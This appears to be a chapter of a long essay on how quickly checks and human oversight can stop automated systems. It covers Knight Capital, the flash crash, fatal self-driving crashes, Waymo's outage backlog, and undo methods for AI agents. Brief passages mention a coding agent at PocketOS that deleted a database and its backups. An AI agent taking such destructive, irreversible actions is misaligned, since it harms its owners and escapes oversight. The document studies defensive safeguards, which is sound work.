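The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC traced the fault to SMARS, a program that split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller child orders for exchanges to fill. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

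In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the code over several days, but one technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work, so the flag still started Power Peg on that server.

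The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Staff could have fixed the server in that time, before it made any bad trades, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders without stopping. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it, and in that time 212 parent orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per parent order. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

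Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened, in an account that temporarily held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. SMARS kept trading while staff looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

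In the latency budget, *d* was therefore short and most of the delay was *c*, the time needed to decide what to do. Staff could have disconnected SMARS without understanding the fault, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Their reluctance is understandable, since SMARS handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and disconnecting it would have delayed many customers' orders.

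### What an earlier stop would have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping SMARS after one minute would have saved about $450 million. The losses were uneven, though. Trading probably sped up when the other servers started trading too, Knight's own orders moved prices against it, and the final loss depended on the price Knight got for its unwanted positions. But even if the first minute had cost five times the average, stopping then would have saved more than $400 million.

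Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If it had, the limit could have stopped SMARS much sooner. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, and at that rate they passed the limit in less than a second. Knight's final loss was about 7% of the value of the positions. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

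Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing that system without checking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under a rule meant to prevent this kind of failure.

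### Limits applied before an order leaves

That rule, 15c3-5, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access to one, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It requires controls "reasonably designed" to keep out of the market both erroneous orders and orders that exceed "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds in the aggregate" for a customer or for the broker. Erroneous orders are those that break price or size limits, singly or together within a short time, or that "indicate duplicative orders", a description that fits Power Peg's child orders well.

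The SEC postponed some of the requirements until November 2011, but all of them applied by the time Knight failed. The requirements don't specify numerical thresholds, so each broker sets its own. This makes sense because a loss that a large bank would barely notice could ruin a small broker. But it also lets a broker conclude too easily that its controls are good enough. Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and decided they complied, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

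Most of Knight's controls checked orders on the way into SMARS, but the error arose inside it. One limit capped the prices SMARS could use, but it did not apply to these 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened. The SEC wanted a check immediately before orders reached the market, after the last program that could change them had run.

The European Union's rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires firms to block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume and to limit how many messages they send. Firms must also count how often a trading strategy repeats, and after a set number of repeats the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. At Knight, by contrast, trading continued until somebody decided to stop it.

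In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) treated these requirements as still in force. Its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how it expects firms to apply them. Firms must have hard blocks, which traders cannot override on their own or evade by splitting an order. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn a trader that an order is approaching a limit. It suggests requiring an active step to proceed, such as retyping the order. That may reduce the habitual approval found among users of coding agents, though traders can presumably learn to retype orders without thinking.

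ESMA also wants firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, in case the program gets stuck in a loop. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares, the firm's limit is 2,000 shares per order, and a faulty program keeps sending child orders of 100. Each child order is within the limit, however many the program sends. A check on the running total would block the eleventh.

These controls do not depend on how a program chose its orders, so they suit AI as well as simpler software. ESMA notes that some firms use advanced AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals that conventional programs then act on, often with no human intervention. It wants firms to account for this when they set their limits. The rules still apply if a person approves each order, because trading counts as algorithmic when a program chose the price, quantity or timing. But limits on order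 size and price would not stop an AI system from making many unwise trades of ordinary size at ordinary prices, and it could lose a great deal of money before it reached the firm's overall loss limit.

After a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed how firms used these limits. Most firms had them, but ESMA found that practices often differed and were "not always robust".

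### Five seconds to raise an alert

RTS 6 adds checks during and after trading in case an erroneous order passes the limits.

| Check | Requirement | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders | Block orders outside set limits | Before the order enters the market |
| Real-time monitoring | Alert staff to unexpected trading | "Within five seconds after the relevant event" |
| Response to an alert | Take remedial action, including leaving the market if necessary | "As soon as possible" |
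| Kill function | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders | "Immediately" |
| Surveillance for market manipulation | Produce alerts that staff can act on | Start of the next trading day, or the end of it if the process is partly manual |

The five-second limit covers only detection. At Knight's average rate, a firm would make about 7,400 trades and lose $850,000 in five seconds, then lose another $10.2 million for each minute it spent deciding what to do. RTS 6 sets no time limit for that decision, probably because a regulator cannot know in advance how complicated a fault will be. A firm can set its own limit, for example by having software stop the algorithm if nobody has cleared the alert within 30 seconds.

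RTS 6 requires the trader in charge of an algorithm to monitor it, along with a risk control function that does not answer to that trader. ESMA says that the head of the trading desk is not independent enough for the second role, and that an IT department lacks the power to challenge a trader. Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which was well placed to look for the fault but had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the system.

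The kill function only cancels orders that are still waiting, so it would have done nothing about Knight's 4 million completed trades. It also may not stop a faulty program from sending new orders, so RTS 6 separately requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions". A sudden stop can also cause losses. If a program buys shares and is about to sell matching futures to protect the firm against a fall in price, stopping it between the two leaves the firm exposed to that fall.

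Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for every order. This would have helped the staff at Knight, who could see the positions but not where they came from.

### What a pause of five seconds did

An exchange can pause everyone's trading at once. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Part of the selling was in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., a single algorithm sold about 35,000 of these contracts, worth around $1.9 billion. By 2:45:28, orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.

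The pause was designed for stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Suppose the price is 1,000 and three traders have stop orders at 990, 980 and 970, while the only buyers are offering 980, 970 and 960. If the price falls to 990, the first stop order sells at 980. That triggers the second, which sells at 970 and triggers the third, which sells at 960. If a new buyer had offered 990 in time, the first order would have sold at that price and the other two would not have been triggered.

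The US futures regulator, the CFTC, told a hearing soon after the crash that CME's system looks for this kind of chain among the waiting orders. If the chain could move the price beyond a set amount, the system pauses trading so that new orders can come in.

The pause seems to have worked. CME Group (2010), describing its own safeguard, said that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders and ultimately led to the rally. According to FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*, CFTC staff found that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices quickly returned to normal afterwards. The number of orders waiting on each side stayed much lower than before, so another large sale could still have moved the price a long way. A single event also cannot show whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

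The system only had to calculate how far the waiting stop orders could push the price. Nobody had to judge which of the orders were sensible, which no person could have done in five seconds. Other traders then had their own reason to help, because they could buy contracts that looked cheap. Five seconds is long enough for a trading program to place an order, and perhaps for a person already watching the screen.

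A short pause is less useful when nobody is ready to act during it. If the coding agent at PocketOS had waited five seconds before deleting the database, no outsiders would have had an incentive to save the data. The pause would have helped only if a program had used the time to check the command, or if somebody had happened to be watching.

Five seconds may be too short even in a market. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that members of a committee advising the US regulators thought the pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after a major news event. Traders would then have to work out what the news meant before they knew what price to offer. The SEC and the exchanges chose a much longer halt for individual shares. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a trial that halted trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if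 its price had risen or fallen by 10% in the previous five minutes.

### Cancelling trades afterwards

The pause in futures did not undo trades already made in shares. Some brokers had posted stub quotes, which are placeholder prices so far from a share's value that nobody expects to trade at them. When the real buyers disappeared, a valuable share could sell for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR.

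Exchanges and regulators decide whether a trade is "clearly erroneous" largely by its price. A rule from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, sets out how far that price must be from a reference price, such as the price of the previous trade. For a share worth more than $50, the threshold is 3% during normal market hours and 6% outside them. If an event affects between five and 19 securities within five minutes, the threshold is 10%, and for 20 or more it is 30%. The higher thresholds for large events leave more bad trades standing, but fewer people who traded in good faith have their trades cancelled.

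Thresholds like these do little to help a firm in Knight's position. Its orders went into 154 stocks, so the 30% threshold would apply. The SEC found that Knight's trading contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of those stocks, including 37 that moved by more than 10%. Many of the trades were probably too close to the normal price to qualify for cancellation, even though Knight had not meant to make any of them.

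The deadlines for disputing or cancelling a trade are short. According to a FINRA notice, a trader who wanted the NASDAQ exchange to review a trade in 2003 generally had to complain in writing within 30 minutes, or by 10:30 a.m. for trades in the first half hour of the day. For shares that trade outside the exchanges, FINRA's *11893. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in OTC Equity Securities* lets a FINRA officer cancel a trade without waiting for a complaint, but the officer must act as soon as possible, and no later than the start of trading the next day. Either party can normally appeal, but if a great many trades are involved, the officer can make the decision final at once to keep the market orderly.

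The hurry is necessary because the other party may already have traded again. Suppose a faulty program sells 1,000 shares worth $60 each for $48 each, and the buyer immediately resells them for $59 each, making $11,000. If the exchange cancels the first trade, the second still stands, because $59 is within 3% of the proper price. The buyer then has to buy 1,000 shares at $60 to deliver on the second trade, which turns its profit into a $1,000 loss. The firm with the faulty program gets its shares back and loses nothing.

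An exchange can instead adjust the price of the erroneous trade. If it raised the price to $58.20, 3% below $60, the buyer would keep a profit of $800 and the firm would lose $1,800. This is a form of compensation, and it seems fairer here because the firm that made the mistake pays for it. It works less well when somebody has bought a share by accident and does not want it at any price.

Traders also need to know in advance when an exchange will cancel trades. Somebody who buys during a crash risks having the purchase cancelled but not the later sale. If the rules are unclear, cautious traders will stay away just when a pause is supposed to attract them. After the flash crash, CME Group called for uniform standards, set beforehand, for cancelling trades or adjusting their prices.

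US markets have since relied more on preventing bad trades than on cancelling them. Under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, exchanges keep trades in a share within a price band that moves with the market. The SEC (2022) published a proposal by FINRA to make its own rules on erroneous trades permanent but limit when a review would be available. The exchange MIAX Pearl (2022) proposed a similar restriction for regular trading hours. A firm whose program makes an unwanted trade inside the band will therefore usually have to keep the trade and bear the loss.

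## Automated driving, where a pause to check can cost the margin

A five-second pause is safe on an exchange because no trades happen in the meantime. A car travelling at 44 mph covers more than 320 feet in that time. In most of the earlier cases, a check held back the action that might do harm. But software that waits to confirm a danger on the road holds back the correction, usually the brakes, while the car carries on towards whatever is in front of it. The hold *h* then moves to the other side of the latency budget, because it adds to the time needed instead of the time available:

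*d* + *h* + *c* + *s* < *T*.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

### The last 5.6 seconds at Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the following sequence, in which "lidar" means a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

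| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is not moving |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a vehicle again, still not moving |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | It predicts that the vehicle will travel along the next lane |
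| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It finds a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around, and a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The pause ends, and the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
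| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing like this.

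Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". The software paused when avoiding a collision would require braking harder or more abruptly than Uber allowed it to. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from making its cars brake violently. That was a reasonable worry, since a car that brakes suddenly can be hit from behind. Other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the test cars were in autonomous mode, although the NTSB does not say that sudden braking was the cause.

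When the pause began, it was already too late for the car to stop before the impact within Uber's limits on braking. Under those limits, the car needed about 134 feet to stop from 44 mph, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. To stop in time, it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before the impact, or no more than 3.5 seconds after the radar first detected the pedestrian. The software took 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger, and the pause then used up 1 of the remaining 1.2 seconds.

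Harder braking might still have saved her. Police found that the car could slow at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. By a rough calculation, it was 73 feet from her when the pause began and 12 feet from her when it ended. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

Volvo's simulations support this. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In the simulations, the factory system started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. It avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movements, because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Uber's experience suggests that this is optimistic.

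Uber's software also had a rule against braking hard if that would only make a collision less severe. If it could not avoid the crash within its limits after the pause, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, so its response was weakest in the most dangerous situations.

After the crash, Uber removed the pause and let the software brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact. It also made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. But it had also cut its maximum testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, so this result does not show that the original worry was mistaken at higher speeds.

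### How quickly a person can take over

Uber relied on the operator to act during the pause, but the software did not alert her when it began. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

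The car's data include one measurement of her takeover time. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. The alert before the crash gave her 0.2 seconds. An alert at the start of the pause would have given her 1.2 seconds, and in the simulations, Volvo's factory-fitted warning would have given her 2.5 seconds. A single takeover is only a rough guide, and she might have reacted faster to the sight of a pedestrian. But the earlier alert called for one obvious response, whereas in an emergency she would also have had to work out what was wrong.

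A driver who is watching the road can respond without waiting for an alert. Uber's car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with the crash site 243 feet ahead under streetlights. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors.

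It is hard to stay attentive for long, though. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing camera. Uber later restored the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor when the person driving looks away for several seconds. Users of coding agents who approve commands out of habit at least see a prompt for each one, whereas the operator at Tempe had nothing to respond to until the last fifth of a second before the crash.

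### Pulling over with a pedestrian beneath the car

A car that has already stopped can usually wait safely. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, stopped with her beneath it and then drove on. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines timelines from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

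| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane about 21 feet ahead, and braking now would prevent contact |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find the taxi already moving |
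| 5.8 | The software responds to a slipping wheel by starting to stop the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, such a stop does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Pulling over is sensible after a side scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others.

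According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent found that the car drove on because its software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop. A default response like this works only if the software has understood the situation correctly, so it fails in the cases where the software is most likely to need it.

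The taxi had some evidence that should have made it wait. It had tracked the pedestrian until shortly before the collision and then lost her, and a left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A much cruder check limited the harm. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel spin, and the software reacted to the slip without recognising the cause. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

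The taxi stood still for only 0.05 seconds before it pulled over. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, so a wait of just over 3 seconds would have let them see the video before the car moved. They probably would have understood it, since Koopman finds that they seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. Waiting would have done little harm beyond blocking a lane for a few seconds, whereas the one-second pause at Tempe took most of the time that was left. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without permission from the remote staff.

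Review after the fact also went badly. A law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those meetings but did not point out the dragging. Internet problems probably kept officials at three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, partly because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not told it about the dragging.

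### Keeping safe options open during a slow check

The Cruise taxi could have kept all its options open by staying where it was. A moving car or drone has to plan ahead to keep its options open, because once it gets too close to an obstacle, for example, it can no longer stop in time. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) describe a method for this, called AESOP, in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. A fast detector flags unusual scenes, a slower language model chooses how to respond, and a planner keeps safe options available until the model responds.

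The detector compares each new scene with stored ordinary scenes from the robot's earlier experience. Software describes each scene in words, and a small language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. For example, if a clear landing pad has a similarity of 0.97 to the closest stored scene and a burning one has a similarity of only 0.80, a threshold of 0.90 triggers an alarm only for the burning pad. Sinha and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 95% of ordinary scenes pass. The other 5% are false alarms, which is tolerable because an alarm only starts a second check.

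The second check is a large language model. It receives the scene description and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a nearby field, and selects whether to continue or use one of the fallbacks. The method assumes that the model responds within *K* time steps.

At each step, the planner calculates one route to the robot's goal and several fallback routes, each ending in a region where the robot can safely remain. Let *uᵢ*(*k*) be the command that fallback route *i* gives *k* steps from now. For every pair of fallback routes *i* and *j*, the planner requires

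*uᵢ*(*k*) = *uⱼ*(*k*) for every *k* from 0 to *K*.

The fallback routes are therefore identical until the model's answer is due. After an alarm, the robot follows this shared part, so every fallback is still reachable when the answer arrives. Before an alarm, the route to the goal has to share only its first command with the fallback routes, so the robot can make nearly normal progress.

In one simulation, a delivery drone could land in a car park or a field if its destination was unsafe. The detector raised an alarm 2.5 seconds into the flight. *K* was 15 steps of 0.1 seconds each, so the two fallback routes stayed together for another 1.5 seconds, until 4.0 seconds. On this shared stretch the drone slowed down and descended. It slowed down because a fast drone would have flown past one of its landing places before the answer came, although nobody had programmed it to slow down after an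 alarm.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the fallback the model chooses, within a set time after the alarm. The proof assumes that a safe route existed at the start, that the robot moves as its mathematical model predicts, and that the answer arrives within *K* steps. They also simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment.

| Planner | Reached the fallback the model chose |
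|---|---|
| Looks for a fallback route only after the model answers | 15% |
| Keeps fallbacks reachable but ignores the model's delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The 100% is expected from the proof, so the middle row is more informative. The planner in that row always had a fallback when the alarm came, but it kept flying normally while waiting for the model's output, and the available fallbacks had often changed by the time the output arrived.

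The simulations did not test whether the model chose well. In a separate test, GPT-4 judged written descriptions of unusual things an air taxi might encounter. When it reasoned step by step, it called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. In the other 11% of dangerous cases, the planner would have taken the aircraft back to its original route.

The method also depends on knowing how long the model takes. For a real drone, the object detector and the small language model together took about 0.05 seconds. GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step, took 3.1 seconds on average, and GPT-4 took 18.9. The researchers queried GPT-3.5 500 times and set *K* to 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of its answers. No answer was late in their flights, but if 1 answer in 20 is late, the guarantee fails for 1 alarm in 20. They leave open whether a robot should choose a fallback automatically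 when time runs out. Automatic choices can turn out badly, as the pullover in San Francisco did.

Those timings date from 2024, but language model checks can still take about 3 seconds, as tests on coding agents in *Shall We Approve?* showed. A drone or car using a check that slow would need a planner that allows for the wait.

At Tempe, the car could still have stopped within its braking limits only during the first 3.5 seconds after it detected the pedestrian. A 4.3-second answer would have come too late unless the car slowed down while waiting, as a planner of this kind would have made it do. But the detector would first have had to raise an alarm, and it might not have, because Uber's software classified the pedestrian for much of the time as a vehicle or a bicycle in the next lane, which is an ordinary sight. Sinha and colleagues had a similar problem in simulated driving. Their best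 text-based detector was about 94% accurate when they corrected the descriptions of each scene, but only about 70% with the descriptions that the object-recognition software produced.

### When a whole fleet asks for help

How long a check takes can also depend on how many others are waiting for one. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

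The taxis belonged to Waymo, and their software was designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requested a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

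A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they handle 40 a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. *c* has risen from 30 seconds to more than 15 minutes, even though people are answering as fast as before. Waymo has not said how many requests its cars made or how long they waited.

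A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days will underestimate this risk, because cars on those days need help at different times and for unrelated reasons, whereas in a power cut they all need it at once. The staff who answer may also develop approval fatigue after confirming hundreds of dark traffic lights.

Waiting in the road is a reasonable fallback for one confused car, but it works much less well for a fleet. Some of the taxis were blocking one another, according to a post by Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may therefore need to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. During the power cut, Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

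Waymo's main remedy is sending its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. That should work better than hiring enough people for the worst day, because most of the cars' requests were about the same thing and one answer could cover them all. The cars will presumably cross more intersections without a check, including some where a police officer is directing traffic and the usual rule for a dark signal does not apply. If the shared information is wrong, every car that receives it could make the same mistake at once. Waymo could reduce that risk by keeping the check for intersections where something besides the dark signal is unusual.

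## Undoing an agent's actions, and the actions that cannot be undone

People can often return software to something close to its earlier state, but only if somebody saved that state or prepared a way to reverse the action before the agent acted. Good undo tools make it safer to let an agent work without approval, but any action they don't cover needs a check before it takes effect.

### Snapshots, staging, transactions and sagas

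A snapshot is a saved copy of a file, disk or database at one moment. Instead of copying everything, many systems keep only the old versions of the pieces that change afterwards. Restoring a snapshot undoes the agent's later changes, but also changes that people wanted to keep. Suppose an online shop takes a snapshot at noon, an agent corrupts its price list at 12:10 and staff notice at 12:30. The snapshot has the right prices but none of the orders placed since noon. Staff could restore only the price list, but would then have to find the orders that used wrong prices. The snapshot also has to be stored where the agent can't change or delete it, unlike the backups at PocketOS.

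Staging with a delayed commit avoids the need to restore anything. The agent makes its changes in a separate area, and they reach the live system only when somebody commits them, so undoing them before then means discarding the staged version. Software projects do this when an agent edits a copy of the code and an engineer decides whether to accept it. The method stops working when the agent needs an outside response to plan its next step. For example, an email held in staging can't get a reply, so the agent can't plan any step that depends on one.

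A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all. To move $100 between two accounts, the database has to subtract it from one and add it to the other. It logs its changes, so if the power fails between the two steps, it can use the log to undo the first. Other users never see the money missing from both accounts. But this works only among systems whose operators have agreed to take part, and a hotel, an airline and a card company will not lock their records while they wait for an outsider's agent to decide.

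Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser method in a 1987 paper called *Sagas*. They split a long job into steps *A*₁ to *Aₙ* and paired each step except the last with a compensating step, *C*₁ to *Cₙ*₋₁. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps finish, or the job stops after some step *j* and the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

*A*₁, *A*₂, …, *Aⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

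Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, so nothing has to stay locked for long. But other people can see and act on steps that the system later reverses.

### A booking that fails at the third step

Suppose an agent at a travel company is arranging a trip for a customer who has agreed to pay $900. It plans to book a hotel room, charge the customer's card, buy a flight and email the itinerary, in that order. While the agent is charging the card, someone else buys the last seat on the flight.

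| Step | What the agent does | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Books the hotel room | Cancels the booking | A $30 cancellation fee |
| 2 | Charges the card $900 | Refunds $900 | A $27 card fee, and several days' wait for the customer |
| 3 | Tries to buy the flight, and fails | None needed | Nothing |
| 4 | Would have emailed the itinerary | None needed | Nothing |

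The agent refunds the card first and then cancels the room. The company has lost $57, and the customer has no trip and must wait a few days to get the $900 back. If the hotel was full after step 1, it may also have turned away another guest, who won't hear that the room is free again.

In this example, the agent knows that step 3 failed, but the airline's computer might not answer at all. It may have sold the ticket and lost the connection before confirming. An agent that assumes failure will then refund a customer who has a seat, and an agent that tries again may buy a second ticket. The usual protection is a unique label on each request. If the airline receives the same label twice, it returns the result of the first request without selling another ticket. Compensations need the same protection, because the refund request can also get lost.

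A better order of steps would have avoided most of the cost. Card companies let a seller reserve an amount on a card without collecting it, and some airlines and hotels will hold a seat or a room for a while. The agent could have reserved the room, the seat and the $900, and paid only once it had all three. When the flight turned out to be full, it would have released the room and the $900. In general, an agent should leave the steps that are hardest to reverse until last, after everything that is likely to fail.

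In an ordinary saga, a programmer knows the steps in advance and writes a compensation for each. An AI agent often chooses its steps as it goes, so either the makers of its tools have to supply the compensations or the model has to generate them.

### Tests of undo for AI agents

GoEx, which Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described in 2024, was an early attempt to undo an agent's actions and to limit the harm from those that could not be undone. Its designers thought people would find it easier to judge what a model had done than to judge the code it proposed to run, so the agent acted first and a person then accepted the result or undid it. For databases and files, GoEx relied on existing methods such as transactions and version control. For actions on outside services, a language model could write the reversing command, such as one that deletes a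 message the agent has just posted. Where no reversal existed, GoEx limited in advance what the agent could access. GoEx was mainly a design, and later systems supplied more of the measurements.

In 2025, Chen, Pan and colleagues built STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. If a repair leaves the service worse than before, STRATUS undoes it and tries something else, and it refuses to take actions it could not undo. On two sets of test problems, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. STRATUS differed from those agents in other ways too, so the improvement can't all be attributed to undo. But undo plausibly makes an agent more successful as well as safer, since a second attempt is more likely to work if the damage from the first has been reversed.

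*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot of the files before an agent's action and restores it if the action fails. In tests, the system restored the files after every failure and intercepted every high-risk command. It added about 1.8 seconds (14.5%) to each protected action. Over a session of 100 such actions, the delay would total about 3 minutes, which few users would mind if the alternative was answering 100 approval prompts.

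A perfect score is less surprising here than it would be for a monitor, because restoring a file is mechanical and doesn't require judging whether the action was wrong. Restoring from a snapshot works as long as the action's effects stay in the files, but it would not undo an email that the agent sent along the way.

*Atomix* (2026) delays effects where it can until they are safe to commit, and records those that must happen immediately so that it can compensate for them later. When the researchers deliberately introduced faults, agents that could retry within transactions completed more tasks. SagaLLM (2025) also uses compensating steps, for plans that several language models carry out together. Neither system can create a compensating action where none exists. All this work suggests that undo already works well inside systems the agent's owner controls, but much less is known about how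 often it succeeds elsewhere.

### What undo cannot reach

Disclosure is the clearest example of an action that can't be undone. If an agent emails a password to the wrong person, the owner can make it useless by changing it, but there is no similar fix for emailing a patient's diagnosis. Deleting the message helps only if nobody has read it, and the sender often can't tell whether anyone has. Sending a correction may not erase the original's effect on readers, just as jurors who heard an interpreter's wrong "Yes" may still be influenced by it after the interpreter corrects it.

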